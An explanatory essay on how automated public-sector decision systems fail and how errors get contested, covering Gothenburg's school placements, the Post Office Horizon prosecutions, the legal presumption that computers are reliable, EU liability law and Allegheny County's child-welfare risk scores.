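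She appealed, and the Administrative Court of Appeal declined to take the case. She then appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court. While she waited, the city's auditors published their report on the placements, and she submitted it as new evidence. The court refused leave to appeal without giving reasons, as it is entitled to do. No court examined the program, so none found it lawful.

### What the auditors found, and who benefited

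In March 2021, the auditors gave the politicians on the school board an *anmärkning*, the more serious of the auditors' two grades of criticism, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021). They still recommended freeing the board from liability for the year.

The auditors, who did not have to beg for documents, reported ten months after Kronblad sued. Their findings matched most of what Kronblad had inferred from the outside. The program measured straight lines instead of walking routes and gave too little weight to parents' wishes. The auditors also found that some schools were in the system under the wrong address, which the placements alone would hardly have revealed. They established that the administration had disregarded the warnings, made only spot checks and issued decisions that the responsible official had not seen. They also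 criticised the administration for communicating poorly with the politicians.

Kronblad writes that about 700 children spent all of lower secondary school at the wrong school. The notice for a seminar she gave, Stockholm School of Economics' *AI and Algorithms in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), puts the number of pupils at schools where a lawful program would not have placed them at more than 1,000, and at one point in her chapter she writes of thousands. The figures may differ partly because some count pupils before the city's corrections and others after. The number is also hard to determine in principle, because many allocations would have been lawful, and a child at the wrong school under one might be at the right school under another.

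Later pupils did better, but little of this was due to the auditors, because the city had started making changes before they reported. In August 2020 the director of the school administration, Bengt Randén, apologised and announced a reorganisation, with placement rules that would follow the Education Act more clearly (Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020) lists the measures). In January 2021 the distance limit for Years 7 to 9 fell from eight kilometres to six (Göteborgs Stad, *Nya regler för skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola*, 2020). Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2021) reports that 85 percent of those who listed a school in the next round got their first choice.

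The city could have stopped the system by withholding the placements in April or running them again in May or June, before the school year began. A rerun would have taken places away from families who were happy with them, which the city had promised not to do. By the time the auditors reported, the pupils had been at their new schools for most of a year, and moving them again would also have done harm.

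### How an organisation avoids seeing harm

Kronblad later analysed the case with Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring of the Stockholm School of Economics. Their paper, *When Justice Is Blind to Algorithms* (2024), argues that institutions could have understood a simple program but failed to because of "organizational ignoring". The Stockholm School of Economics' *Justice blind to algorithms?* describes this as a pattern in which public bodies keep themselves and others from seeing a system's faults instead of dealing with them.

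In Gothenburg they see it happening in three ways. The first was avoidance, when the administration dismissed warnings and chose not to look at the results. The second was concealment, when it withheld the code, told the politicians too little and described the program as a support tool. The third was denial by the courts, which applied rules of evidence from a time when officials made decisions on paper. The avoidance led to a social injustice, the unfair distribution of school places. The concealment and denial added a legal one, because nobody could get the distribution corrected. Kronblad thinks the legal injustice was more serious, because mistakes with new technology are inevitable and people need a way to get them corrected.

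The auditors' findings support the first part of this account well, but the evidence for concealment is thinner. Kronblad's requests went unanswered, but an office with no case-management system and thousands of appeals and transfer requests could have left 20 emails unanswered without intending to hide anything. In her FEPS article, she allows that a public body may make a system opaque unintentionally. "Denial" is also a strong word for judges who applied the ordinary burden of proof, even if they had grounds to shift it. Kronblad's own part in the case matters most here, because the account interprets other people's motives. She is open about her role and remarks that losing may have been the best outcome for her research. Her co-authors were not parties to the suit, but they were interpreting a colleague's dispute.

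### Trelleborg: winning the code

Kronblad never got a ruling on her right to see the code, though a Swedish journalist had won such a ruling about ten weeks before Gothenburg published its placements.

Trelleborg, a municipality of about 46,000 people in the far south, has automated decisions on welfare benefits since 2017. A caseworker handles each person's first application. Recipients must then reapply every month, and a program uses a simple decision tree to check these renewals against official records. If someone's circumstances have changed significantly, the program passes the case to a caseworker. According to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, the software handled about a third of renewals and caseworkers handled the rest. Like Gothenburg, Trelleborg described its system as decision support, on the grounds that a civil servant was formally accountable for every case.

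Fredrik Ramel, a journalist at Swedish public radio, requested the source code under Sweden's rules on public access to official documents. He could not get it from the municipality, and its Danish supplier sent him back there, so he went to court. In February 2020 an administrative court of appeal ruled that he should have the code. The municipality owned the software, which the supplier had written specially for it, and the court saw no harm to anyone in releasing it.

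Ramel was asking for a document, so the court only had to decide whether it was public, and he did not have to show that the program had made a mistake. Kronblad wanted a ruling on whether a program was lawful, and she needed its code to get one. If Gothenburg had formally refused to release the code, she could have gone to court for it first, as Ramel did, although the city might have argued that it was a trade secret if a supplier had owned it.

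Releasing code has risks too. When other journalists asked for Trelleborg's code, the files they received contained personal data about residents (hundreds of them, according to Journalism++'s *Algorithm investigations*). That is a good reason to check files before releasing them, but not to keep the program's rules secret.

Simon Vinge, an economist at a union that represents social workers (and later co-editor of the book with Kronblad's chapter), asked Trelleborg for something different, an explanation that people without programming knowledge could follow. After nearly a year without a proper answer, he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, and the municipality then sent him a screenshot of the decision tree. A clear version of such a diagram may be more useful to expert staff than the code. A headteacher in Gothenburg could not have audited the program, but would have understood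 a box labelled "straight-line distance to school".

### An ordinary mistake?

Tim Worstall thinks the affair has little to do with algorithms. In the Adam Smith Institute's *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, he argues that forgetting to account for the river in the program was a human mistake, and that the real problem was that the authority wouldn't admit or fix it. He recommends relying less on bureaucracies rather than on algorithms.

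He is right about the cause. Kronblad herself says the program was easy to understand and compares it to a white box wrapped in black paper. The outside reviewers described confused instructions and no system for tracking cases, failings that any badly run office might have. An administrator using a ruler and a paper map could have made the same mistake about distance.

But the administrator would have made the mistake while working through the placements, and might have noticed that a child from Majorna was about to cross the river. The program applied the mistake to every pupil at once, and the city published the results without anyone reading through them. Automation also changed what a parent had to prove. When an official makes a decision, a court can ask that official for the reason. In Gothenburg, the official who had formally decided had not seen the placements, and the reason for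 them was in code that the city did not hand over. Kronblad wants the burden of proof reversed in such cases, and people in Britain have called for the same reform since the Post Office scandal.

Worstall's argument does count against the claim that the technology made the placements impossible to explain. The city could have told parents in May 2020 that it had measured distances in straight lines, and they would have understood at once what had gone wrong.

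## The Post Office Horizon case: when the law presumes the computer is right

Horizon was accounting software that the Post Office began installing in its branches across the UK in 1999. It was neither municipal nor AI, but it shows more fully than any city's system what can happen when the people who use a system every day have to prove it wrong. Horizon led to over 900 wrongful prosecutions, according to Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight*. Nearly all ended in convictions, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting, and some of those convicted went to prison.

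Most of the defendants were sub-postmasters, self-employed people who run local branches under contract, often from a village shop. They knew the work thoroughly but had no training in software. Fujitsu supplied and ran Horizon, and the Post Office itself approved it. The Post Office, which claimed to have lost the money, also investigated the suspects and brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself, as English law allows.

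### A shortfall at the counter

Sub-postmasters and their assistants entered every stamp sale, pension payment and bank deposit into Horizon, which used these entries to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, a week at first and later about a month, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. Horizon would show the same £500 shortfall whether an assistant had stolen £500, a clerk had handed out £500 too much or a bug had recorded a £500 deposit twice.

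Occasionally the size of a shortfall revealed its cause. In 2015 an operator at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so the operator pressed Enter again, and Horizon ended up recording the same delivery four times. Its records now showed £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Someone who had just received a single £8,000 delivery could work this out, because the shortfall was exactly three times that amount. Most shortfalls had no such clue, and a sub-postmaster could check a month's transactions line by line and find every entry plausible.

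Fujitsu held the evidence that could have settled the matter. Its engineers kept a log of known errors and a ticket for each incident they investigated, so they could often tell whether the same fault had affected other branches. Fujitsu also held the full audit record of each branch's transactions. Some of its staff could add or change transactions in a branch's accounts remotely, without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible.

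When sub-postmasters reported a shortfall, the Post Office generally treated it as a debt. Their contract made them liable for losses from their own carelessness or error, and the Post Office took this to cover any shortfall they could not explain. Many who rang the helpline remember being told that nobody else had the problem. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions, and her shortfall of about £2,000 doubled.

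From 2005, Horizon gave sub-postmasters no way to mark a shortfall as disputed at the end of an accounting period. They could make it up with their own money, accept it and settle later, or declare that the cash was there. They could not open the next period's accounts until they did one of these. Declaring cash that isn't there is the crime of false accounting. Hamilton pleaded guilty to it, and the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. The procedure for closing the accounts therefore produced some of the evidence of dishonesty.

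Sub-postmasters who went to court still did not get the records. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the High Court found no evidence of a fault in Horizon and ordered him to pay the debt and £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had a computing expert at her trial in 2010, but the defence could not obtain much of the data the expert wanted. The prosecution relied on a Fujitsu engineer. The jury convicted Misra of stealing £74,000, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

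That same year, Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss a bug that could make a branch's accounts look balanced at the counter while the central system still held a discrepancy. They noted that the bug might affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Misra's lawyers did not hear of the meeting.

### What the High Court found in 2019

Alan Bates and 554 other claimants eventually sued the Post Office as a group. Together they could pay for an expert with the time to read thousands of Fujitsu's error logs and tickets, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. In the High Court's Horizon Issues judgment (2019), Mr Justice Fraser held that the original version of the software, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He found that its successor was better but still had a significant number of bugs, and that only the version introduced in 2017 was far more robust.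 He also found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu had been able to alter those accounts remotely. An appendix to the judgment, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the bugs and the years they affected branches.

Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. Days before the judgment, the Post Office had agreed to settle for £57.75 million. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because of failures in investigation and disclosure, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act that overturned hundreds more at once.

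No sub-postmaster could have halted Horizon or stopped the Post Office from using the system's figures as evidence. The Post Office largely stopped using them as evidence after 2013, when a barrister advised it that its Fujitsu witness had failed to tell courts about known bugs.

The dispute continues over Capture, an earlier Post Office program. Lord Beamish, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the first Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

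### From proof to presumption

English law once put the burden of proof on the party using computer evidence. Section 69 of a 1984 act barred computer output unless that party showed that "at all material times the computer was operating properly", or that any malfunction had not affected the output's accuracy. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reports that in 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that proposes law reforms, recommended repealing the section without a replacement, and that Parliament did so in 1999. Horizon was just reaching the branches at the time. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office had supported the change.

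Since 2000, a common-law presumption that computers are reliable has applied. It grew out of an older rule for mechanical instruments, under which courts assumed that a traffic light or speedometer had worked unless they had reason to doubt it. A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence that the software may not have been working correctly, and the party relying on the output must then prove that it was. The defendant doesn't have to prove a fault conclusively but does need specific evidence, which for a sub-postmaster was in Fujitsu's logs.

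The presumption's contribution to the convictions is harder to judge than campaigners sometimes suggest. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, published by Post Office Scandal, a site that has followed the affair closely, reports no known sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. It seems to have worked more as a habit of mind, with lawyers and judges assuming that the computer worked and looking to the defendant for an explanation.

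Section 69 might not have protected the defendants either. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the tills had been working properly, so a statement from a Fujitsu employee would probably have been enough too. But the old rule would at least have made the Post Office call somebody to vouch for Horizon in every contested case, and the defence could have asked that witness about the error log.

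### Is the presumption worth keeping?

The practical argument for the presumption is that proving computers reliable would take too much time and money. Almost every prosecution now includes computer-produced evidence, and the Ministry of Justice notes that section 69, if reinstated today, might cover text messages and social media posts. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes a 2024 exchange in which ministers told Parliament that changing the burden could impede prosecutors and cause long delays. A guilty driver could demand proof that the breathalyser worked just to waste the court's time. Baroness Kidron answered that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it can hardly stay "above the law".

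Another argument for the presumption is that most machines work most of the time. The Law Commission relied on the view that "most computer error is either immediately detectable" or comes from wrong data going in. That fits a traffic light, because everyone at the junction can see when both directions show green. Horizon's bugs were often invisible at the counter, so on this view the natural suspect was the person who had typed in the data.

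The Post Office's expert in the group action argued similarly that Horizon had processed so many accounts that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected this argument. As with the scan-car fines, errors that are rare among all cases can make up a large share of the flagged cases, and the courts saw only branches with a shortfall.

The most serious objection is that the organisation with access to the logs could say nothing and win. A presumption is fair if the other side has a realistic chance of rebutting it, and Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, warns that without that chance it becomes a cause of miscarriages of justice. Defenders of the rule can reply that the fault lay with the prosecutor rather than the law. Prosecutors in England already have a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions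 largely because the Post Office broke that duty.

That reply is right about the Post Office, but the interaction between the two rules matters more than it suggests. A prosecutor discloses what seems relevant, and a log of the computer's errors in other branches does not seem relevant if everyone assumes the computer worked. The defendant needs that log to raise a doubt about the computer, but can't get it without raising the doubt first. The court in Gothenburg left Kronblad in much the same position over the school-placement code.

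### Reform by procedure

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still appropriate. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs. It would exclude evidence that a device merely captures, and gave text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts as examples. The English motorway cameras would fall into both categories, since they capture photographs but their software determines which speed limit applied.

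The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because criminal justice now uses AI models whose outputs are probabilities. It recommends three tiers of scrutiny and would put the burden on prosecutors and developers. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* gives an example from the courts. In August 2025 it emerged that the courts service had covered up a bug in its own software that made evidence disappear from view or get lost.

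The call for evidence closed in April 2025. By the following February, peers had lost patience, and Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an amendment by Baroness Chakrabarti and three others that would have brought section 69 back. In March they returned with a version that did more to address the objection about cost. It would have abolished the presumption but let a court admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, so a text message that both sides accepted would not have needed an expert. In all other cases, the court would have had to satisfy itself that the evidence was reliable.

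Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House that, as the minister had written, digital evidence in France must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and systems in Germany must meet formal test protocols. He said the criminal courts in those countries had not ground to a halt. The Conservative spokesman, Lord Keen, also favoured removing the presumption. But the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

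So far the rules have changed little. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked, then approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes a modest aim for the draft, which is to encourage compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility". One of those conditions, in a 2003 act, requires proof that the information a person entered into a machine was accurate, but the same section expressly preserves the presumption that the device was properly set. Better compliance would therefore test the information entered more than the computer's processing of it.

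The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which came into force on 5 October, do not include even this draft. They leave the part on hearsay, where the draft would go, unchanged. At the start of December 2026, the presumption still appears to be the law.

Changing only the criminal rules would not cover most of what cities do, because disputes over parking charges, benefits and school places usually go to tribunals or civil courts. Arbuthnot asked the minister to change the civil rules as well, which matters because the Post Office ruined Castleton in a civil court. Kidron asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Changing the burden of proof would answer only part of that question.

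### Disclosure and presumed defects in EU law

The EU has tried to address access and proof together, though in compensation law rather than criminal law. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Claimants must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. But once they have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and can require it in an understandable form.

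A maker that fails to disclose faces a presumption that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Sometimes the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, but it has to do so with evidence. (The EU's AI Act has a presumption that favours makers, for systems built to official standards.)

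Under rules like these, Fujitsu would have faced consequences for withholding its error log, but most sub-postmasters would still have had no claim for the money they lost. The directive compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, which excludes nearly all wrong parking fines, refused benefits and unlawful school placements. It might cover harm caused by an emergency-call system that sent an ambulance to the wrong address.

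The directive also targets manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, so a city that only uses a system is normally not liable under it. A city that wrote its own software, or substantially modified someone else's, might count as a manufacturer, but lawyers could dispute whether running a public service is the commercial activity the directive requires. Systems that cities already have stay under the 1985 rules, which contain no such duty to disclose.

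The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have applied more directly to municipalities. It covered claims that someone was at fault. A court could have ordered both the provider of a high-risk AI system and the organisation using it to disclose evidence about the system. If either refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care and, under certain conditions, that the breach had led to the AI's output. National law would still have decided which losses counted and when a resident could sue a public body. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The directive would not have applied to Horizon or Gothenburg's school program, since neither was AI.

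### BOSCO: seven years for the source code

In Spain, the courts shifted the burden through transparency law. BOSCO, a national program that does not use machine learning, checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, an open-government campaign group, concluded that BOSCO was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount, and in 2018 it asked the government for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts upheld the refusal.

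In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered the government to provide access to the code. The court recognized a public interest in examining a program that helps decide people's rights, and held that the government's reasons for withholding the code did not outweigh that interest. As in the Trelleborg case, the dispute was about a document, so the government had to justify keeping the code secret.

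The ruling is a strong precedent for programs that apply fixed rules, because a reader can compare the code with the law and find a wrong rule without looking at any household's file. It would have helped a sub-postmaster less, because Horizon was a huge system whose bugs appeared only under certain conditions, and its source code could not show whether one of them had affected a particular branch on a particular evening. To find that out, Misra's expert would have needed Fujitsu's error log and the branch's audit record.

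## Allegheny County's child-welfare scores: do staff notice when the machine is wrong?

Sub-postmasters knew something was wrong because the cash in the till did not match the figure on the screen. Officials who work with risk scores rarely get such a clear sign, because a score is a prediction and there is nothing to count. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault showed child-welfare staff wrong scores for more than a year. Researchers later calculated the correct scores, so they could measure how often staff had followed the wrong ones.

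### How the score enters the decision

People who suspect abuse or neglect of a child can call the county's hotline. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of some reports, including those of sexual abuse or bodily injury. For most others, the county can investigate the family or dismiss the report.

Since August 2016, staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that a university team built from nearly 77,000 earlier reports. It uses records the county already holds about the people in a report, such as earlier child-welfare reports and criminal history. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), it estimates the probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. The software converts this into a score from 1 to 20, and if a report concerns several children, staff see only the highest score. The first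 version also predicted whether the hotline would receive another report about the child, and displayed the higher of the two scores. The county later dropped the second prediction because a family can be reported repeatedly without any serious abuse or neglect.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff use the score. Before running the tool, a call screener gathers information, assesses the child's risk and safety, and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then gets the whole file, including the score, and makes the final decision. Neither can see why a score is high or low. The social worker who investigates never sees the score.

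A very high score makes investigation the default. In the first version, a score of 18 or more for removal from home produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which a supervisor could override only by recording the reasons. The current version shows "high-risk protocol" instead of the number when the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16. It also has a "low-risk protocol" that makes dismissal the default when the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both protocols, and the department reports that they regularly do.

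No outside body seems to have certified the tool. The county chose it through a competitive tender, commissioned an ethical review that found it appropriate, and paid outside evaluators to study its effects. The department sets the rules for its use, so the department, not the hotline, has the authority to halt it. The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use in October 2026.

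### Scores with the history missing

When a screener ran the tool, it looked up the family's records in the county's databases. From the launch until late 2017, some of these queries wrongly returned zero. The tool could therefore count a parent with several earlier reports as having none and still display a normal-looking score. Tests on stored records could not have revealed the fault because it was in the live queries. The county eventually found it, fixed it and told researchers about it.

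*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the score staff saw with a score recalculated afterwards from the correct data. It excludes reports on which staff had no choice, leaving 11,802. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, so the evidence comes from the minority that were not.

Staff decisions depended on more than the displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They also investigated around 30 percent of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the reports whose recalculated scores were that low. When a report should have carried the mandatory flag, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

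The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. After visiting a family, a social worker decides whether to offer services. In the 11 to 15 band, more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low received services, compared with 15 percent of the others. The investigators had not seen either score, so they can't have based their decisions on the scores.

Staff changed which families they investigated after the tool arrived, but they didn't always follow it. The share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent among reports that qualified for the mandatory flag, or would have qualified before the tool existed. Across all reports, it stayed at about 45 percent.

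### What kind of mistake staff corrected

These results don't prove that anyone thought a score was wrong. A screener who had already decided to investigate might have paid little attention to a low number. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a follow-up also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found signs that the scores influenced decisions mainly when they were high. So staff may have avoided the consequences of some wrongly low scores because they gave low scores less weight. The result for the child is the same, but an official who ignores a score won't report a fault in it.

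The fault was also unusually easy to work around, because staff could still read the correct history in the databases. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a model that has the right facts but gives them the wrong weight. Some of the difference between the two scores also came from hindsight, because the recalculation used records that had changed since the call, such as which adult was the suspected perpetrator. De-Arteaga and her colleagues think this had only a small effect.

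Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff discounted them, except in the highest band. When the tool displayed a mandatory flag that the recalculated score did not justify, staff investigated 57 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for all displayed flags. The follow-up's statistical model adjusts for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. In that model, a wrongly displayed flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 67 percent. The estimate is imprecise and does not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance, but they describe the pattern as a slight automation bias in cases where dismissal needed a supervisor's approval.

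Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a false alarm. Allegheny's staff mostly avoided errors of omission but were less successful at avoiding errors of commission. One plausible reason is that the two mistakes have very different consequences for the screener. If a screener dismisses a report with a high score and the child comes to harm, people will ask why. A needless investigation mostly burdens the family, and few others will hear of it.

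Even so, staff often overrode the flag, the tool's strongest recommendation. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports 61 percent agreement with the flag between December 2016 and November 2018. Cheng and colleagues, who counted children and used a different selection of reports, found that supervisors had dismissed 21 percent of those flagged.

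### Racial disparity with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy in which the tool's score alone determined which reports the county investigated. Every report with a score of 15 or more, the range that the screen labelled "high", would have been investigated. Between August 2016 and May 2018, this policy would have led to investigations for 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points when staff made the decisions using the tool.

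After the researchers had written the paper, the county told them that its own analysts used a different dataset and different rules for selecting cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work with the county's data. The gap between the tool and the staff hardly changed:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
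|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Staff with the tool had much less disparity than the tool alone, but the top row shows that they had about as much before it arrived. They seem to have kept most of the tool's disparity out of their decisions without much reducing their own. The choice of cut-off also matters, because 15 gives nearly the largest gap of those the researchers tried, though staff had the smaller gap at every cut-off.

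The county views the tool more favourably, citing research that covered a later version and used reports unaffected by the tool as a comparison group. In that research, the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percent to 1.8 percent. Both findings can be right, since one compares staff with a hypothetical automated hotline and the other compares them with their own past decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, also found that giving workers access to a score reduced racial disparity among children with low scores. It suggests that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

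None of this shows how large the gap should be. Some of it could reflect greater need, and an investigation can bring useful services as well as distress.

The corrected data did reverse another result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the staff (51.0 percent against 46.5), but in the second it was less accurate (48.4 against 50.4). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. A screener who has handled a few hundred calls has less data than these researchers had, and so can't tell either.

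### What the caller said

The researchers also watched nine screeners and four supervisors at work in 2021 and interviewed them. Staff said they judged the whole report and adjusted for what the tool left out. Most importantly, the first version's inputs covered a family's demographics and its history with public services, but not what the caller had just alleged. Two families with identical records would get the same score even if one caller described an untidy kitchen and the other a toddler alone at night.

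Records also go out of date. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), a survey for the county, found that only half of the screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. Some pointed out that a family might already be getting services that were improving its situation. The history that raised the family's score would still be in the records.

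The tool was also built to answer a different question from the one screeners face. It predicts events over two years, while a screener has to decide whether someone should visit a child now. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging workers by the tool's targets to scoring players at a game they are "not actually playing". This is a fair point, but if any disagreement can be put down to a difference of purpose, nobody can tell whether the worker or the tool was wrong.

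Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool, gave much the same reasons for disagreeing with it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of the caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they rarely changed the decision, explaining that the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context. The researchers found no opposition to algorithms in principle. Staff who respond this way are well protected against a faulty score, but they may also learn little from a correct one. Psychologists call the extreme form of this response algorithm aversion, and it may help explain why accurate alerts did not significantly improve emergency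 dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests in a Copenhagen trial.

### Officials who went along with the machine

Other studies give less reason for confidence. The lowest override rate comes from the Polish job centres, where software profiled job seekers from their answers to 24 questions, and the profile determined what help they could get. Advisers changed the profile in about 0.6 percent of cases, and managers sometimes forbade them to change it. The software is unlikely to have been right nearly every time, because it used only a questionnaire to sort a whole country's unemployed into three groups. The figure would also miss cases where an adviser changed an answer instead of the profile.

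In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, reported an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The participants knew the work, but their decisions in the experiment did not affect real applicants.

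Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, got more mixed results in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with conflicting information. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants followed the prediction more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

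The third experiment tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert either, and the effect of stereotypes did not appear. The researchers suspect this was because of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. If so, the civil servants may become less cautious as memories of the scandal fade. The experiments also measured trust in the algorithm against trust in an expert, and participants may have trusted both too much.

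The Danish evidence is more about explaining decisions than about error rates. Danish caseworkers must be able to explain their decisions, and Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits (2023) argue in *Decision-supporting algorithms in the public sector* that tools which put the output ahead of the reasoning make this harder. They draw on a report about caseworkers' experiences with algorithmic risk assessments of newly unemployed people. Even when a score is right and the caseworker agrees with it, the caseworker may be unable to tell the job seeker why it is high.

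The European Data Protection Supervisor would not find the poor results surprising. The EDPS lists several assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed:

- The system will only meet conditions that its designers expected.
- It will hand unusual cases to a person.
- Its output leaves human judgement unaffected.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- The person has real authority to decide.
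- People and machines together do better than either alone.

The Allegheny fault is a good counterexample to the first two, because the software displayed a score despite missing data. Based on the fourth, the EDPS proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions by itself and organise its oversight accordingly. Ben Green, who surveyed government oversight policies, is similarly pessimistic about what people can do. But the Allegheny results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that human oversight fails.

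### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is probably that Allegheny's screeners had independent information. They had heard the call and could open the original records, while participants in a typical experiment have only the file that the researchers wrote for them. But independent information is not always enough. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, although they could see the images themselves. A mammogram can be ambiguous, so a suggestion may change what the radiologist sees in it, whereas a screener can check whether the database contains an earlier report about a family.

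Writing down a recommendation before seeing the score may also help, because it gives the screener something to compare with the score. Fogliato and colleagues describe mixed results from designs in other settings that ask people for their own answer first. Staff who learned the job without the tool may also be better at working without it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked at the hotline before 2016. This does not prove that newer staff miss more errors, since following a good score is usually sensible. But most of the evidence on the fault comes from people trained before the tool existed, and fewer of them will remain each year.

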